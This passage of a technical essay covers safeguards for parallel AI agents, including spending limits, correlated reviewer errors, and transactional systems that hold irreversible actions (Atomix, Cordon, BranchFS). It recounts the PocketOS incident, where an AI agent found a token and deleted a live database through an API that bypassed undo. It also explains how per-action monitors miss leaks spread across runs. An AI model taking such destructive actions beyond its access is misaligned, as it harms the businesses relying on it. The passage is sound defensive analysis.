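The right budget is hard to choose. If the shop owes 200 customers $100 each, its budget has to be $20,000, which is also enough for 200 wrong refunds. Correct and mistaken payments both count against the budget, so a few mistaken workers may use it up before the others can pay customers who deserve refunds. The shop can reduce both problems by releasing the money in stages.

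A counter also works only if the workers' actions have to pass through it. Willison pointed out that even without their email accounts, the AI Village models could have used a browser to register for free accounts elsewhere. Some harms also have no obvious unit to count. With a limit of 50 emails, the models would have annoyed fewer programmers, but Rob Pike would still have received an email if he was among the first 50. In the address example, one worker reads a record and the other publishes one page, so any limit that allows normal work allows both actions.

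### What a central reviewer can miss

The shop could also have a reviewer approve every refund before the software pays it. Consider 1,000 customers whose claims the shop should refuse. Suppose a worker wrongly accepts 10% of these claims and a reviewer would also wrongly accept 10%. How many bad refunds get past both depends on how far their mistakes overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula for the chance that both are wrong:

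p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If the errors are independent, 10 bad refunds get through. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 55. If the reviewer makes exactly the same mistakes as the worker, it is all 100, and the review has achieved nothing.

Choosing a reviewer from another model family may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models by reading their internal activity as they judged true and false claims. With one method, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy also mattered, so a more accurate reviewer from the same family can be the better choice. Adding reviewers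 also has limits. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which nine leading models, judging together, provided about as much independent information as two.

The shop can avoid some shared mistakes by using a different kind of check, such as an ordinary program that compares each refund with the order record. That program will have its own gaps, but there is less reason to expect them to match the model's.

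A reviewer can also miss a problem because it sees only one action at a time. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that is allowed to tell people when its user is free but not why the user is busy. The assistant might offer Tuesday if the user's Monday appointment is an ordinary meeting, but Thursday if that appointment is a confidential interview. Each offer is acceptable alone, and only someone who compares the two cases can tell that the assistant's answer depended on why the user was busy.

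Pandey and colleagues proved that a monitor that sees one run at a time can't detect this kind of leak unless it sometimes raises false alarms. They also showed such a pair of runs to nine language models. The models approved nearly every action when they saw the actions one at a time, but flagged the pair when they saw both runs together.

Many combined harms are easier to catch than that, because a reviewer needs only a record of what has already happened. In another of their tests, a model shared more in total than the user had agreed to in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked whether each action fitted the user's request did not measurably reduce this, but one that tracked the combination prevented it. For the refund job, the reviewer should likewise see the whole batch and its total, not just the next payment.

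Reviewing in stages is especially effective against correlated errors. Suppose the shop starts five of its 100 workers, checks their refunds and only then starts the rest. If all 100 would make the same mistake and the reviewer can recognize it, the mistake affects five refunds instead of 100. If the errors are independent, checking the first five finds only 5% of them on average, so the reviewer has to keep checking. Unless the software held the first five refunds until the check, the shop still has to get that money back.

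## Actions that cannot be undone

Getting a refund back is not the same as never having paid it. The shop has to ask the customer or the bank, and either may refuse. Database designers met this problem early, because their software controlled machines as well as records. The database researcher Jim Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, sorted a program's actions into three kinds:

- **Unprotected** actions can stay as they are if the job fails, such as writing to a temporary file.
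- **Protected** actions are ones that the software can reverse, and must reverse if the job fails, such as changing a database record.
- **Real** actions are ones that nobody can reverse, such as paying out cash from a machine or moving an airplane's wing flaps.

Gray compared the log that makes protected actions reversible to the string Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth. Theseus could follow the string back to the entrance, but he could not undo killing the Minotaur. In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Gray gave the example of handing someone a dollar bill. Afterward he can only ask for it back, which is a new action and does not undo the first.

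His rule was to postpone real actions. The software records each action and performs it only at the commit, when the whole job becomes final. Each postponed action has a number, so a program restarting after a crash can recognize and skip duplicates.

After the commit, the only remedy is what Gray called a *compensating transaction*. If the shop has underpaid someone, it makes a second payment for the difference. Accountants likewise correct a wrong entry by adding another, never by erasing the first. Researchers spent 25 years on more elaborate schemes, with little success in Gray's view. He concluded that the accountants had been right, according to The Register's *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006).

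### The output commit problem

Researchers studying crash recovery ran into the same boundary. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) reviews methods that save a program's state at intervals and return to a saved state after a failure. It models everything outside the system as a special process that can't return to an earlier state. For example, a printer can't undo a character it has printed, and a cash machine can't take back money a customer has left with.

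Before a system sends a message to the outside world, it must make sure it can recover the state that produced the message, whatever fails later. This is the *output commit problem*. Suppose a refund worker decides on $40, emails the customer and crashes before saving its decision. Its replacement starts from an older state and, because a model's output varies, may settle on $60. The shop's records would then contradict the email. Saving the decision before sending the email prevents this.

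Recovering safely from crashes doesn't make it safe to sample repeated attempts at a task. If twenty workers each save their decision and then send an email, the customer gets twenty emails even if the system recovers perfectly from any crash. The software has to hold the emails until the selector has chosen an attempt.

### Four grades of effect

Tools need a finer scale than Gray's, because companies let people cancel some actions freely and charge them for cancelling others. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built software that sits between workers and their tools and treats each effect according to its grade:

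| Grade | Example from the refund job | While the attempt runs | If the attempt loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bufferable | Writing a file of case notes | The software holds the change out of sight | It discards the change |
| Reversible | Marking the order as refunded | The change takes effect at once | The software changes the order back |
| Reversible at a cost | Buying a return label with a cancellation fee | The purchase takes effect at once | The software cancels it and the shop pays the fee |
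| Irreversible | Emailing the customer | The software holds the request | It drops the request |

The practical distinction is between effects the software can hold back and effects that happen immediately and must be remedied later. An action's reversibility also depends on circumstances. A hotel room may be refundable until Friday, and deleting a file is reversible only if someone has another copy.

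It may be reasonable to treat a purchase as reversible when one worker makes it but not when twenty do, because each extra purchase adds to the cost of cancelling and to the chance that a cancellation fails. If twenty workers each buy a return label and the shop wants only one, it has to cancel nineteen, which costs $57 at $3 each. If each cancellation independently has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that all nineteen succeed is 0.95^19, or about 38%, so the shop has about a 62% chance of being left with at least one unwanted label. With a single worker whose attempt fails, that chance is only 5%.

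### Once others have relied on a change

Suppose a worker mistakenly adds $40 to a customer's $100 in store credit. If the shop notices at once, it can restore the old balance. But if another worker has meanwhile added $20 for a late delivery, restoring the balance to $100 would also erase that $20.

Gray proposed recording the change instead of the old value. Subtracting $40 from $160 then leaves the correct $120. This works because additions and subtractions give the same total in any order, and Gray wrote that nobody knew how far the method would generalize. CoAgent's undo actions handle other kinds of change by undoing and redoing later changes in order.

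Now suppose the customer spends $150 of the $160 before anyone notices. Subtracting $40 leaves the balance at −$30, and the order may already have shipped. Changing the balance no longer corrects the mistake, so the shop has to let the customer keep the money, ask for it back or try to stop the delivery.

Software can have a similar chain of consequences. If a program returns to a point before it sent a message, the program that received the message must also return to a point before it arrived. Otherwise the second program has received a message that the first has not sent. The second program may have sent messages of its own, so the rollback can spread until every program is back at the beginning, which Elnozahy and colleagues call the *domino effect*. Parallel workers that share notes make this more likely, since many may read a mistaken note before anyone withdraws it.

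Gray pointed out that if one of those readers has already committed, its work can't be undone. Databases therefore usually hide a transaction's changes from others until it commits. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* argues that this doesn't suit long jobs, because others would have to wait too long to see the changes. It proposes instead to define what counts as an acceptable correction, which can range from an exact undo to a remedy designed for one application. AI workers often run long jobs too, so hiding their changes until they finish delays everyone else, but showing the changes early makes them harder to withdraw.

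*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions, and only 27 offered any form of rollback. Rollback here could mean restoring the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished series of steps, or reversing an outside effect such as a payment. Even fewer works offered the last of these. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after the agent's records were corrupted, or what it cost.

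The figure isn't an estimate for the whole field. Many of the works are about how well agents retrieve memories, where rollback may not have been relevant. But Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback and similar safeguards, so they probably didn't miss a large body of it.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent working on a task in a test environment deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software runs car-rental businesses. According to AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*, the agent was the programming tool Cursor, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the company's volume-level backups were gone as well.

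The database ran on the hosting service Railway. According to the company's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent one request to delete the storage volume. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used a programming interface that deleted it immediately, with no undo. The deletion also spread to the backup records, so the backups appeared unavailable.

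On April 27 Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported, and Railway confirmed that PocketOS had all of it back. Railway keeps separate offsite copies in case of disaster, even for customers who have not set up backups. Restoring the data did not undo the earlier disruption to PocketOS and the rental companies.

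Neither the agent nor Crane had a command that would restore the database, but Railway recovered it. Whether the deletion was irreversible therefore depends on who was trying to reverse it. An orchestrator deciding whether to allow a deletion should assume the deletion is permanent, because it can't count on the provider having another copy.

The case shows how much damage one irreversible action can do, but it is not evidence about concurrency. A single agent caused the damage with one request, and no other worker interfered with it or added to the harm. Twenty agents with the same token would have had more chances to make the same mistake.

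Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. Customers now have two days to reverse a deletion that they previously could not undo. The delay helps only if someone notices in time, which is harder when workers act faster than people can follow.

### How Atomix holds and releases actions

A delay like Railway's gives people time to reverse an action. Atomix tries to keep unwanted actions from happening at all. It groups a worker's tool calls into a transaction, a set that it will accept or cancel together, and handles each transaction in four stages:

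1. **Record.** For each call, Atomix notes which resources the worker read or wants to change and the grade of the effect. Reversible actions run immediately, and Atomix stores a way to undo each one. Bufferable and irreversible actions don't run yet, and the worker gets only an acknowledgment that they are waiting.
2. **Close the set.** When the worker has finished, Atomix seals the transaction. If the worker then tries to read or change anything else, Atomix cancels the whole transaction.
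3. **Wait.** Atomix holds the transaction until all earlier work on the same resources has either committed or been canceled. It then checks whether anything the worker read has changed since, and if so, cancels the transaction and has the worker try again.
4. **Release or cancel.** To release a transaction, Atomix runs the waiting actions in the order in which the worker requested them. To cancel it, Atomix drops the waiting actions and undoes the ones that have already run, starting with the most recent.

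The wait works only if the set of records is final. If a worker could still read another record, Atomix couldn't determine which earlier work might conflict with it.

For the wait itself, every transaction has a number e that gives its place in line, and every resource r has a *frontier*. The frontier of r reaches e once all transactions with lower numbers that touch r have finished. The transaction may commit when

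frontier(r) ≥ e for every resource r that it read or changed

If transactions 5 and 6 both use the refund budget, transaction 6 has to wait for transaction 5. Transaction 7 can go ahead if it concerns only another customer's address.

### Booking one of three trips

Gray's example of a job that strained the database methods of 1981 was a travel agent's, which involves dealing with airlines, hotels and car-rental companies that each regard their part as final. Mohammadi and colleagues give a similar example in which three workers look for the same trip in parallel and the traveler wants only one booking. The workers have to make real requests to find out what is available, so they can't just compare advertised prices.

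Suppose the budget is $1,000. The first worker finds a trip for $900, the second for $1,150 and the third for $960. Each makes a refundable reservation to secure its price, then asks to buy a non-refundable ticket and email a confirmation to the traveler. The second worker finishes first.

Without protection, the second worker's purchase goes through immediately. The traveler is over budget before the other two workers have reported, and then gets two more tickets. Atomix lets the three reservations take effect but holds the purchases and emails. The orchestrator compares the results and chooses the $900 trip. Atomix then drops the losing workers' purchases and emails and cancels their reservations. It releases the first worker's purchase and email only after both losing workers have finished.

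The reservations are the weak point because three of them temporarily tie up seats and rooms for one traveler, which may leave fewer available to other customers. A hotel may also refuse a cancellation or fail to process it. Atomix retries failed cancellations and, if they still don't work, records them for a person to deal with. Gray also suggested sending a message asking a human for help as a last resort.

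Cancellations can fail without anyone noticing, so it helps to have a list of the effects that remain. In one test, Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately made cancellations fail 30% of the time. After retries, 43 of 600 transactions still had effects that had not been undone, and Atomix identified all 43. When the researchers switched off this tracking, the software wrongly reported 36 transactions as clean.

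### Stray emails

The central test concerned 500 emails that should not have gone out because the work behind them had failed or lost. The researchers compared Atomix with simplified versions of other methods:

| Method | Emails that escaped |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation: undo earlier steps after a failure | 400 |
| Checkpoint replay: restore a saved state and try again | 200 |
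| Atomix: hold emails until the commit | 0 |

Compensation did poorly because it starts only after the email has been sent. Checkpoint replay restores the worker's state but doesn't remove the email from the customer's inbox, and the retry can send another copy. In an earlier version of the experiment, 1,200 emails should have been held, but checkpoint replay let 1,351 go out, including duplicates.

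The percentages reflect how many kinds of cancellation a method covers, not how often emails would escape in real use. A separate breakdown lists five reasons for canceling: a failed tool, a losing branch, an out-of-date read, a rejection by a final check and a timeout. For each reason, a method either stopped every email or let them all through. Compensation let them through for four of the five reasons and checkpoint replay for two, which matches the totals of 400 and 200 out of 500 if each reason accounted for 100 emails.

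Another test varied the number of parallel branches. In each of 200 trials, several workers attempted a task and only one was supposed to have any effect. When nothing guarded the mailbox, the number of stray emails was

200 × (number of branches − 1)

| Branches | Losing branches per trial | Stray emails in 200 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 200 |
| 4 | 3 | 600 |
| 8 | 7 | 1,400 |
| 16 | 15 | 3,000 |

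Every losing worker sent its email in every trial. This result in running software matches the arithmetic of the refund job, and it follows from the set-up. The more useful finding is that the same methods left nothing behind in files or database records, because they could undo the losing workers' changes there. Atomix, by contrast, left no stray emails with any number of branches.

Two other methods in the comparison also stopped all 500 emails because, like Atomix, they held each one until a final confirmation. Any software with such a gate can provide this protection. Atomix differs in requiring less work from the developer, at about 17 lines of code per tool compared with about 30 and 50 for the other two.

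### Failures and conflicts

Mohammadi and colleagues also tested whether workers could finish ordinary tasks when tools failed. They made each tool call fail with a fixed probability. Without protection, a call could fail after the tool had done its work but before the reply arrived, as when the refund worker stalls just after emailing the customer.

When each call had a 10% chance of failing, workers completed 73% of 30 retail customer-service tasks with Atomix, 63% with checkpoint replay, 37% with compensation and 27% with no protection. In a larger comparison of 114 runs, workers completed 59% with Atomix and 54% with checkpoint replay, a difference that could easily be chance. Checkpoint replay is about as good as Atomix at getting tasks finished, and Atomix's advantage is in the effects that workers' actions leave behind.

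Most of Atomix's benefit came from handling calls that took effect but appeared to fail. When these were the only faults, Atomix completed 63% of tasks and unprotected workers completed 30%. When the only faults were duplicate deliveries, Atomix completed 67% and unprotected workers 73%, so protection gave no advantage.

A third set of tests had four workers change the same retail orders. To find out which parts of Atomix mattered, the researchers removed one at a time:

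| Version | Broken rules per run | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full Atomix | 0 | 0 milliseconds |
| Does not register what workers read | 4.83 | 0 milliseconds |
| Does not cancel work based on old information | 4.87 | 0 milliseconds |
| Uses one lock for everything | 0 | 113 milliseconds |

Tracking reads and rejecting stale ones are both necessary, as the canary problem suggests. This approach avoids waiting, but workers with stale information have to redo their work. A single lock also prevents errors, but it makes unrelated workers wait for each other. With 64 workers on separate tasks, the average wait was about 2.4 seconds, even though each worker spent only 50 milliseconds planning, which is less than a real model usually takes.

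A smaller test combined conflicts with random failures and used a real model, GPT-4o-mini. Atomix finished 27 of 30 runs cleanly, with an average wait of 0.6 seconds per run, while a single lock finished 22, with an average wait of 1.7 seconds. One of the other methods with a gate finished 28, so this test gives no reason to prefer Atomix to that method.

For all these comparisons, Mohammadi and colleagues wrote their own versions of the rival methods instead of testing commercial products that use similar ones. This makes it easier to see what each mechanism contributes, but a well-configured product might do better than these versions. The retail tests with a single worker used real models, while most of the tests with several workers or branches used scripted ones. Atomix runs inside a single program, so the results don't cover workers spread over many machines.

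### Where holding actions fails

A gate depends on correct labels. When the researchers labeled the email tool as something other than irreversible, Atomix left 200, 600, 1,400 and 3,000 stray emails, as many as the unprotected methods did. In a test of other labeling mistakes, listing too few of the resources a tool touches led to broken rules in 66 of 200 trials, while listing too many led to none but made workers wait unnecessarily. A developer who isn't sure about a tool should therefore label it irreversible and list any resource it might touch.

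Atomix also doesn't check whether an action is sensible. If the orchestrator chooses a bad refund email, Atomix will prevent duplicates but still send the email. In one test, it committed all 22 invalid actions, and rejected them all only after the researchers added a separate check.

Some jobs need two irreversible actions to succeed together. Suppose the chosen trip combines a non-refundable flight and a non-refundable hotel room from different companies. Atomix has to release one purchase before the other. If it buys the flight and the hotel then turns out to be full, the traveler has a ticket but nowhere to stay. Waiting longer before buying can't rule this out. Atomix could hold the room with a temporary reservation before buying the flight, but only if the hotel offers one.

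Holding an action also delays its result. A worker that needs a flight's booking number to arrange an airport transfer gets only an acknowledgment, because nobody has bought the ticket yet. A worker that emails a customer a question has the same problem if it needs the answer to continue. The orchestrator can leave the later step until after the commit, or release the first action early and give up the chance to cancel it. When the work consists mainly of exchanges with other people, the orchestrator may have to commit each message separately, so the early messages will already have been sent if the attempt fails later.

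### Checking the whole job before release

Since a gate has to hold actions anyway, software can use the pause to examine them together. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built *Cordon* to do this. While a worker runs, Cordon applies the worker's file changes to a separate view of the files and puts outgoing messages in an outbox. It also tracks which results the worker derived from which sources. Before releasing anything, it checks the combined record against the user's instructions, the worker's permissions and a set of rules.

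In Cordon's leading example, a worker investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is normal, but the message may reveal something from the key, possibly in altered form, so a filter that looks for the exact key can miss it. Cordon can trace the message back through the summary to the logs and stop it in the outbox.

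Chen and colleagues tested 45 jobs designed to end in a forbidden effect. Workers with no protection caused the effect in all 45. Versions of existing defenses prevented it in 14, detected it only after it had happened in five and missed it in 26. Cordon prevented it in all 45. The researchers built the jobs around dangers that show up across several steps, the kind Cordon is designed to detect, so the result doesn't show how well it would handle unfamiliar dangers. On two sets of ordinary tasks, workers protected by Cordon completed about as many as unprotected workers.

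Cordon also restored files well in 15 trials. Its rollback took a median of 4 milliseconds, left no unwanted changes, and let the worker continue every time. Two common git commands left a median of 73 differences because they ignored new files that git wasn't tracking. A more thorough git cleanup left a median of zero but failed in three trials, where the worker had changed file permissions. Rollback does not apply to messages that Cordon has already released. Cordon keeps a record of those and supports compensation, as Gray's rule would require.

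Atomix waits for competing work to finish, whereas Cordon checks whether one task's actions are acceptable together. Neither check alone would necessarily keep twenty refund workers within the shop's $500 budget. Cordon could if all twenty shared one transaction with a rule about the total, but not if each worker had its own transaction.

Both systems can hold only the actions that pass through them. The agent in the PocketOS case found a token and sent a request directly to Railway, bypassing the website's delete button and its 48-hour delay. A gate attached to a tool called "delete database" would not have intercepted that request if the worker sent it from a command line. Cordon's command-line environment blocks network access by default, which closes this route, but a developer may have to restore access for the worker to do its job.

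## Private copies from which one result is kept

A worker that holds an action back can't see what the action would have done. To find out whether a change breaks the shop's checkout page, the worker has to make the change somewhere and look. Software makes this possible by giving each worker a *private copy* of the files, database or machine to act on. The selector then keeps one copy, and the software deletes the rest.

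Write W1 for the state of the first worker's copy when it has finished, W2 for the second worker's, and so on. If the copies contain everything the workers can change, then

new world = select(W1, W2, …, WN)

The formula again includes a selector, which now chooses among finished copies of the world instead of finished texts. Deleting a losing copy erases that attempt. The workers can't interfere with each other, and their changes don't accumulate, because only one set is kept. Workers that act then have all three properties that sampling relies on.

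In practice a copy never contains everything. Let C be the part of the world that the software copies and R the rest. If the selector keeps worker k's copy, then

new C = C after worker k's changes

new R = R after every worker's changes

If twenty workers process the same refund in private copies of the order database but share a working email account, the shop can keep one copy and discard the rest, but the customer still receives twenty emails.

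Private copies suit repeated attempts at one task. When workers divide a task, the shop needs every worker's changes, so someone has to merge the copies, and the conflicts between workers return.

### Backup tasks in MapReduce

Google was running duplicate workers this way two decades ago. *MapReduce* (Dean and Ghemawat, 2004) describes software that spreads a large computation over hundreds or thousands of machines. A programmer supplies a *map* function, which processes one piece of the input, and a *reduce* function, which combines the results. To count the words in a collection of documents, map workers list the words in their share of the documents, and reduce workers add up the entries for each word.

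One slow machine can delay a whole job, for example if a faulty disk reads 1 megabyte a second instead of 30. When a job is nearly finished, MapReduce therefore starts a backup of every task still running and accepts whichever copy finishes first. Sorting about a terabyte of data on roughly 1,700 machines took 891 seconds with backups and 1,283 seconds without. In the slower run, the last five tasks finished 300 seconds after all the others. Backups typically add only a few percent to the computing a job needs.

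Both versions of a task may finish, so MapReduce must ensure that only one counts. Each running task writes to private temporary files. When a map task finishes, its worker reports the names of its files to a master program, which ignores a second report for the same task. When a reduce task finishes, its worker renames its temporary file to the final name. The renaming is *atomic*, meaning it happens completely or not at all. If both versions of a reduce task finish, the later file replaces the earlier one, and the final file contains the output of exactly one version.

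Either run's result can be kept if both runs give the same output, as they did for most of Google's map and reduce functions. When the output can vary, MapReduce offers a weaker guarantee, because one reduce worker may have read the first run of a map task and another the second. AI workers' output can vary in this way. Suppose a worker summarizes the refund policy and then fails, and its replacement writes a slightly different summary. If some refund workers have read the first summary and others the second, they may treat identical customers differently, even though every file is intact.

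The private files protect only MapReduce's own output. Dean and Ghemawat left it to the programmer to make other side effects atomic and idempotent. This was manageable because the side effects they had in mind were extra files, which a program can also write under a temporary name and rename at the end. The same method doesn't work for sending an email, which can't be done provisionally and made final later.

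MapReduce also couldn't accept several files from one task as a single unit. Tasks whose files had to agree with each other were supposed to give the same output every time. That requirement had never been a problem in practice, but it could be for AI workers. If two runs of the same refund task each write a letter and a payment record, the shop could keep the letter from one and the payment record from the other.

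### Fork, explore and commit

An AI worker may change much more than its output files, since it can install software, edit settings and create files while running tests. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, present BranchFS, a file system that gives each worker its own version of an entire folder. It works in three stages:

1. **Fork.** BranchFS creates a branch for each worker and makes the original folder read-only.
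2. **Explore.** The workers run at the same time, and each sees only the changes in its own branch.
3. **Commit or abort.** When a worker succeeds, BranchFS applies its changes to the original. If a worker gives up, BranchFS deletes its changes.

BranchFS uses *copy-on-write* to create a branch without copying the whole folder. All the branches read the same original files, and BranchFS copies a file into a branch only when the worker there first changes it. If a worker deletes a file, BranchFS adds a marker to that branch that hides the file from that worker but not from the others. If twenty workers each edit one 50-kilobyte file in a 10-gigabyte project, full copies would take up 200 gigabytes, while copy-on-write needs about 1 megabyte. The saving is smaller when workers edit large files, because changing one character makes BranchFS copy the whole file.

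Creating a branch took 292 to 317 microseconds, and the time hardly depended on whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. Committing a 1-megabyte change took 2.1 milliseconds. A call to a language model takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, so branching adds negligible time by comparison. File reads ran at 19% of normal speed in the basic mode and 82% with a shortcut for unchanged files.

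When the first worker commits, BranchFS invalidates the other branches because they started from a version that is now out of date. This avoids merging and lets the orchestrator stop as soon as one attempt passes its tests. But a quick solution that exploits a gap in the tests may be committed before a slower one that works. Wang and Zheng also provide a library with a mode that waits for every worker to finish, then commits the highest-scoring branch.

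BranchFS isolates only files. If a worker sends a message over the network or operates a device, aborting its branch doesn't undo it. Wang and Zheng acknowledge this and suggest holding such actions until the commit, as Atomix does. They also propose a new command for the Linux operating system that would reliably stop a losing branch's programs, but they had not built it.

### Ten attempts at a desktop task

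Workers that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard need a copy of the whole machine. A *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that software can save, duplicate and delete, can provide one. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, used repeated attempts from the same starting state in three steps:

1. Several workers attempt the task, each from start to finish.
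2. For each action, a model compares the screenshots before and after it and writes down what changed. This catches cases where a worker clicked "Save" and wrongly assumed that the file had been saved.
3. A judge model compares these accounts of all the attempts and picks one.

The method was tested on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks on Ubuntu Linux. With OpenAI's GPT-5, one attempt succeeded 62.6% of the time on average, and choosing among ten attempts raised this to 69.9%. Choosing among five attempts by GPT-5 and five by Claude Opus 4.5 raised it to 72.6%, about the same as the human score of 72.36%.

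On the 159 tasks where GPT-5's ten attempts included both successes and failures, the judge picked a success 78.4% of the time according to the benchmark's automatic checks. People who reviewed its apparent mistakes found that many of the chosen attempts had worked, which raised the figure to 92.8%. Each attempt cost 72 cents and took about 15 minutes. Ten attempts therefore cost $7.20 per task, plus 3 cents for judging, for a gain of about seven percentage points.

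Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues assume that the attempts are independent. They warn that workers on a user's live desktop could interfere with each other, and that separate virtual machines don't fully solve this. The machines may still share an email account, cloud drive or shopping cart. If ten workers each add the same printer to a shared cart, it will contain ten printers, whichever attempt the judge picks.

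This problem rarely arises in the OSWorld tests. The benchmark has 369 tasks, but the researchers followed common practice and left out eight that require a Google Drive login. The measured gain is therefore weak evidence about tasks in which several attempts change the same online account.

Software can also use a virtual machine to try out several actions before choosing one. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model propose three actions at each step. For each one, they saved and reset the machine's state, carried out the action, and recorded real screenshots of what followed, up to three steps ahead. A judge then chose an action based on the screenshots. In tasks that workers completed, fewer than 1% of the previewed states differed from what happened later, mostly because of details such as advertisements.

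Even so, the previews added little when the model also had a tutorial for the task, though they did help when it had none. With a tutorial and a limit of 50 steps, Qwen3-VL-32B had a success rate of 57.4% without previews and 58.0% with three-step previews, a difference well within the variation between runs. For the stronger Qwen3.8-27B, the rates were 71.0% and 72.3%.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the judge often failed to recognize progress or completion, even when given the real outcome. They tested fairly small models, and a stronger judge might make better use of the previews. Private copies make it safer to try actions, but trying more actions helps only if the selector correctly identifies which ones worked.

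### Copying programs while they run

A worker's machine also runs programs that keep data in memory. If software restores only the files, a program may still rely on the contents of a file that no longer exists. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves and restores files and programs together. In the paper's software-repair tasks, an average step changed 12.2% of the memory that programs were using and only about 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox saves these changes instead of the whole machine.

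DeltaBox saves files by freezing the current layer of changes and putting an empty layer on top for new ones, so it can restore the files by switching layers. It saves a program by keeping a paused copy in memory, and restores it by starting a new copy from the paused one. The new copy shares the paused copy's memory until it changes something. Saving a state takes 10.83 milliseconds, while the worker is waiting for the model anyway, and restoring one takes 1.86 milliseconds on average.

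On the same tasks, two other systems, E2B and CubeSandbox, took about a second to save a state and half a second to restore it. A simpler method, which copied the folder and repeated all of the worker's earlier actions, took 14.2 seconds to restore. The difference matters most when software searches through many alternatives. Managing saved states took up 39–51% of the total time with Dong and colleagues' comparison methods, but only 1–2% with DeltaBox. DeltaBox can also start up to 64 workers from one paused program, taking 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds per worker.

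### Sharing the software but not the data

DeltaBox copies running programs with little overhead, but workers may not need separate copies of every program. Eight workers practicing on the same web shop need separate accounts and orders, but one running web server can serve them all. In *CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), each worker has private data, and the software directs each request to the data of the worker that sent it.

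With eight workers on a benchmark of visual web tasks, this cut memory use per worker from 1,745 megabytes to 190 and additional storage from about 6,500 megabytes to 13. The system also completed 6.2 times as many runs in the same time. The gains were smaller for desktop tasks, where it completed about three times as many runs and used about a third of the memory.

Sharing software makes isolation harder to guarantee, because someone has to list every resource that a worker might change, and anything missing from the list may become shared state. Old and new data can also get mixed up if the software switches a worker to new data before its earlier requests finish. In a stress test, this happened in all 100 trials when the software didn't wait for those requests, and in none when it did.

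Another reason for caution is that models scored higher in CUA-Sandbox than in ordinary separate containers in all twelve comparisons, in one case by ten percentage points. Sharing a web server shouldn't make a model more capable, so the two setups may have differed in some way besides cost. Yan and colleagues say their isolation method still needs testing with a wider range of changes.

### Changes to a remote database

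DeltaBox and CUA-Sandbox can't restore data that another company holds. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a worker that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report about its corrections. If software restores only the local files, the report disappears but the corrections remain.

Planarian saves the local files and programs and records how to reverse each change to the remote database. When a worker's request would change a row, Planarian saves the old values in the same transaction. To go back, it restores those values, starting with the most recent change, and then restores the local state. It rejects any request that it can't reverse. The prototype can reverse remote changes only in SQL databases. In tests on system-administration and database tasks, Planarian increased completion time by 1% to 3%.

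Compensation, which reverses the changes made by a failed attempt, works for attempts made one after another but not for parallel ones. If two workers use the same remote database, each sees the other's changes until Planarian reverses them, and reversing one worker's changes could disturb the other's work. So Planarian blocks a worker in a new branch from using the remote service unless the service can create a separate branch for it.

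Retrying in sequence also has an advantage, because the worker can remember what went wrong. Planarian restores the worker's surroundings to an earlier state but keeps the worker's record of failed attempts. In the video game Mario, a worker that could go back to earlier points scored 15 times as high as one that couldn't. Part of the gain came from the act of taking snapshots of the game, which may have changed the game's timing.

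The four systems copy different things:

| System | Private to each worker | What remains shared | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BranchFS | Changed files | Network services and devices | About 0.3 milliseconds to create a branch |
| DeltaBox | Changes to files and to programs' memory | Outside services | 10.83 milliseconds to save and 1.86 to go back |
| CUA-Sandbox | Data that the worker can change | Running software | 190 megabytes of memory per worker on visual web tasks |
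| Planarian | Files and programs | Remote databases, unless they offer branches | 1–3% more time |

The costs come from different tests, so they don't show which system is most efficient. For the refund job, the column listing what is shared matters more than speed, because none of the four systems can make a private copy of a customer's inbox.

### Databases that can branch

Some databases can make the branches that Planarian needs. Neon, a database hosting service, uses copy-on-write to give each branch what looks like a complete database without duplicating all the data. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI agents on Neon created 20 times more branches than humans and performed 50 times more rollbacks. If both figures have the same basis, agents rolled back 2.5 times as often per branch as humans did.

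These figures come from a single sentence that doesn't specify the period or whether the comparison is per user. They suggest that agents already use branches to try things and discard them, but they are weak evidence of how much more often agents do this.

The same researchers expect databases to need thousands of nearly identical branches, with all but one discarded. They think current copy-on-write systems are still far from handling this. Much of the work in these branches would be repeated. When they had a model make 50 attempts at each of a set of database questions, often less than 10–20% of the pieces of work were distinct. A database could therefore do the common parts once and share the results.

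### Starting a step before it is needed

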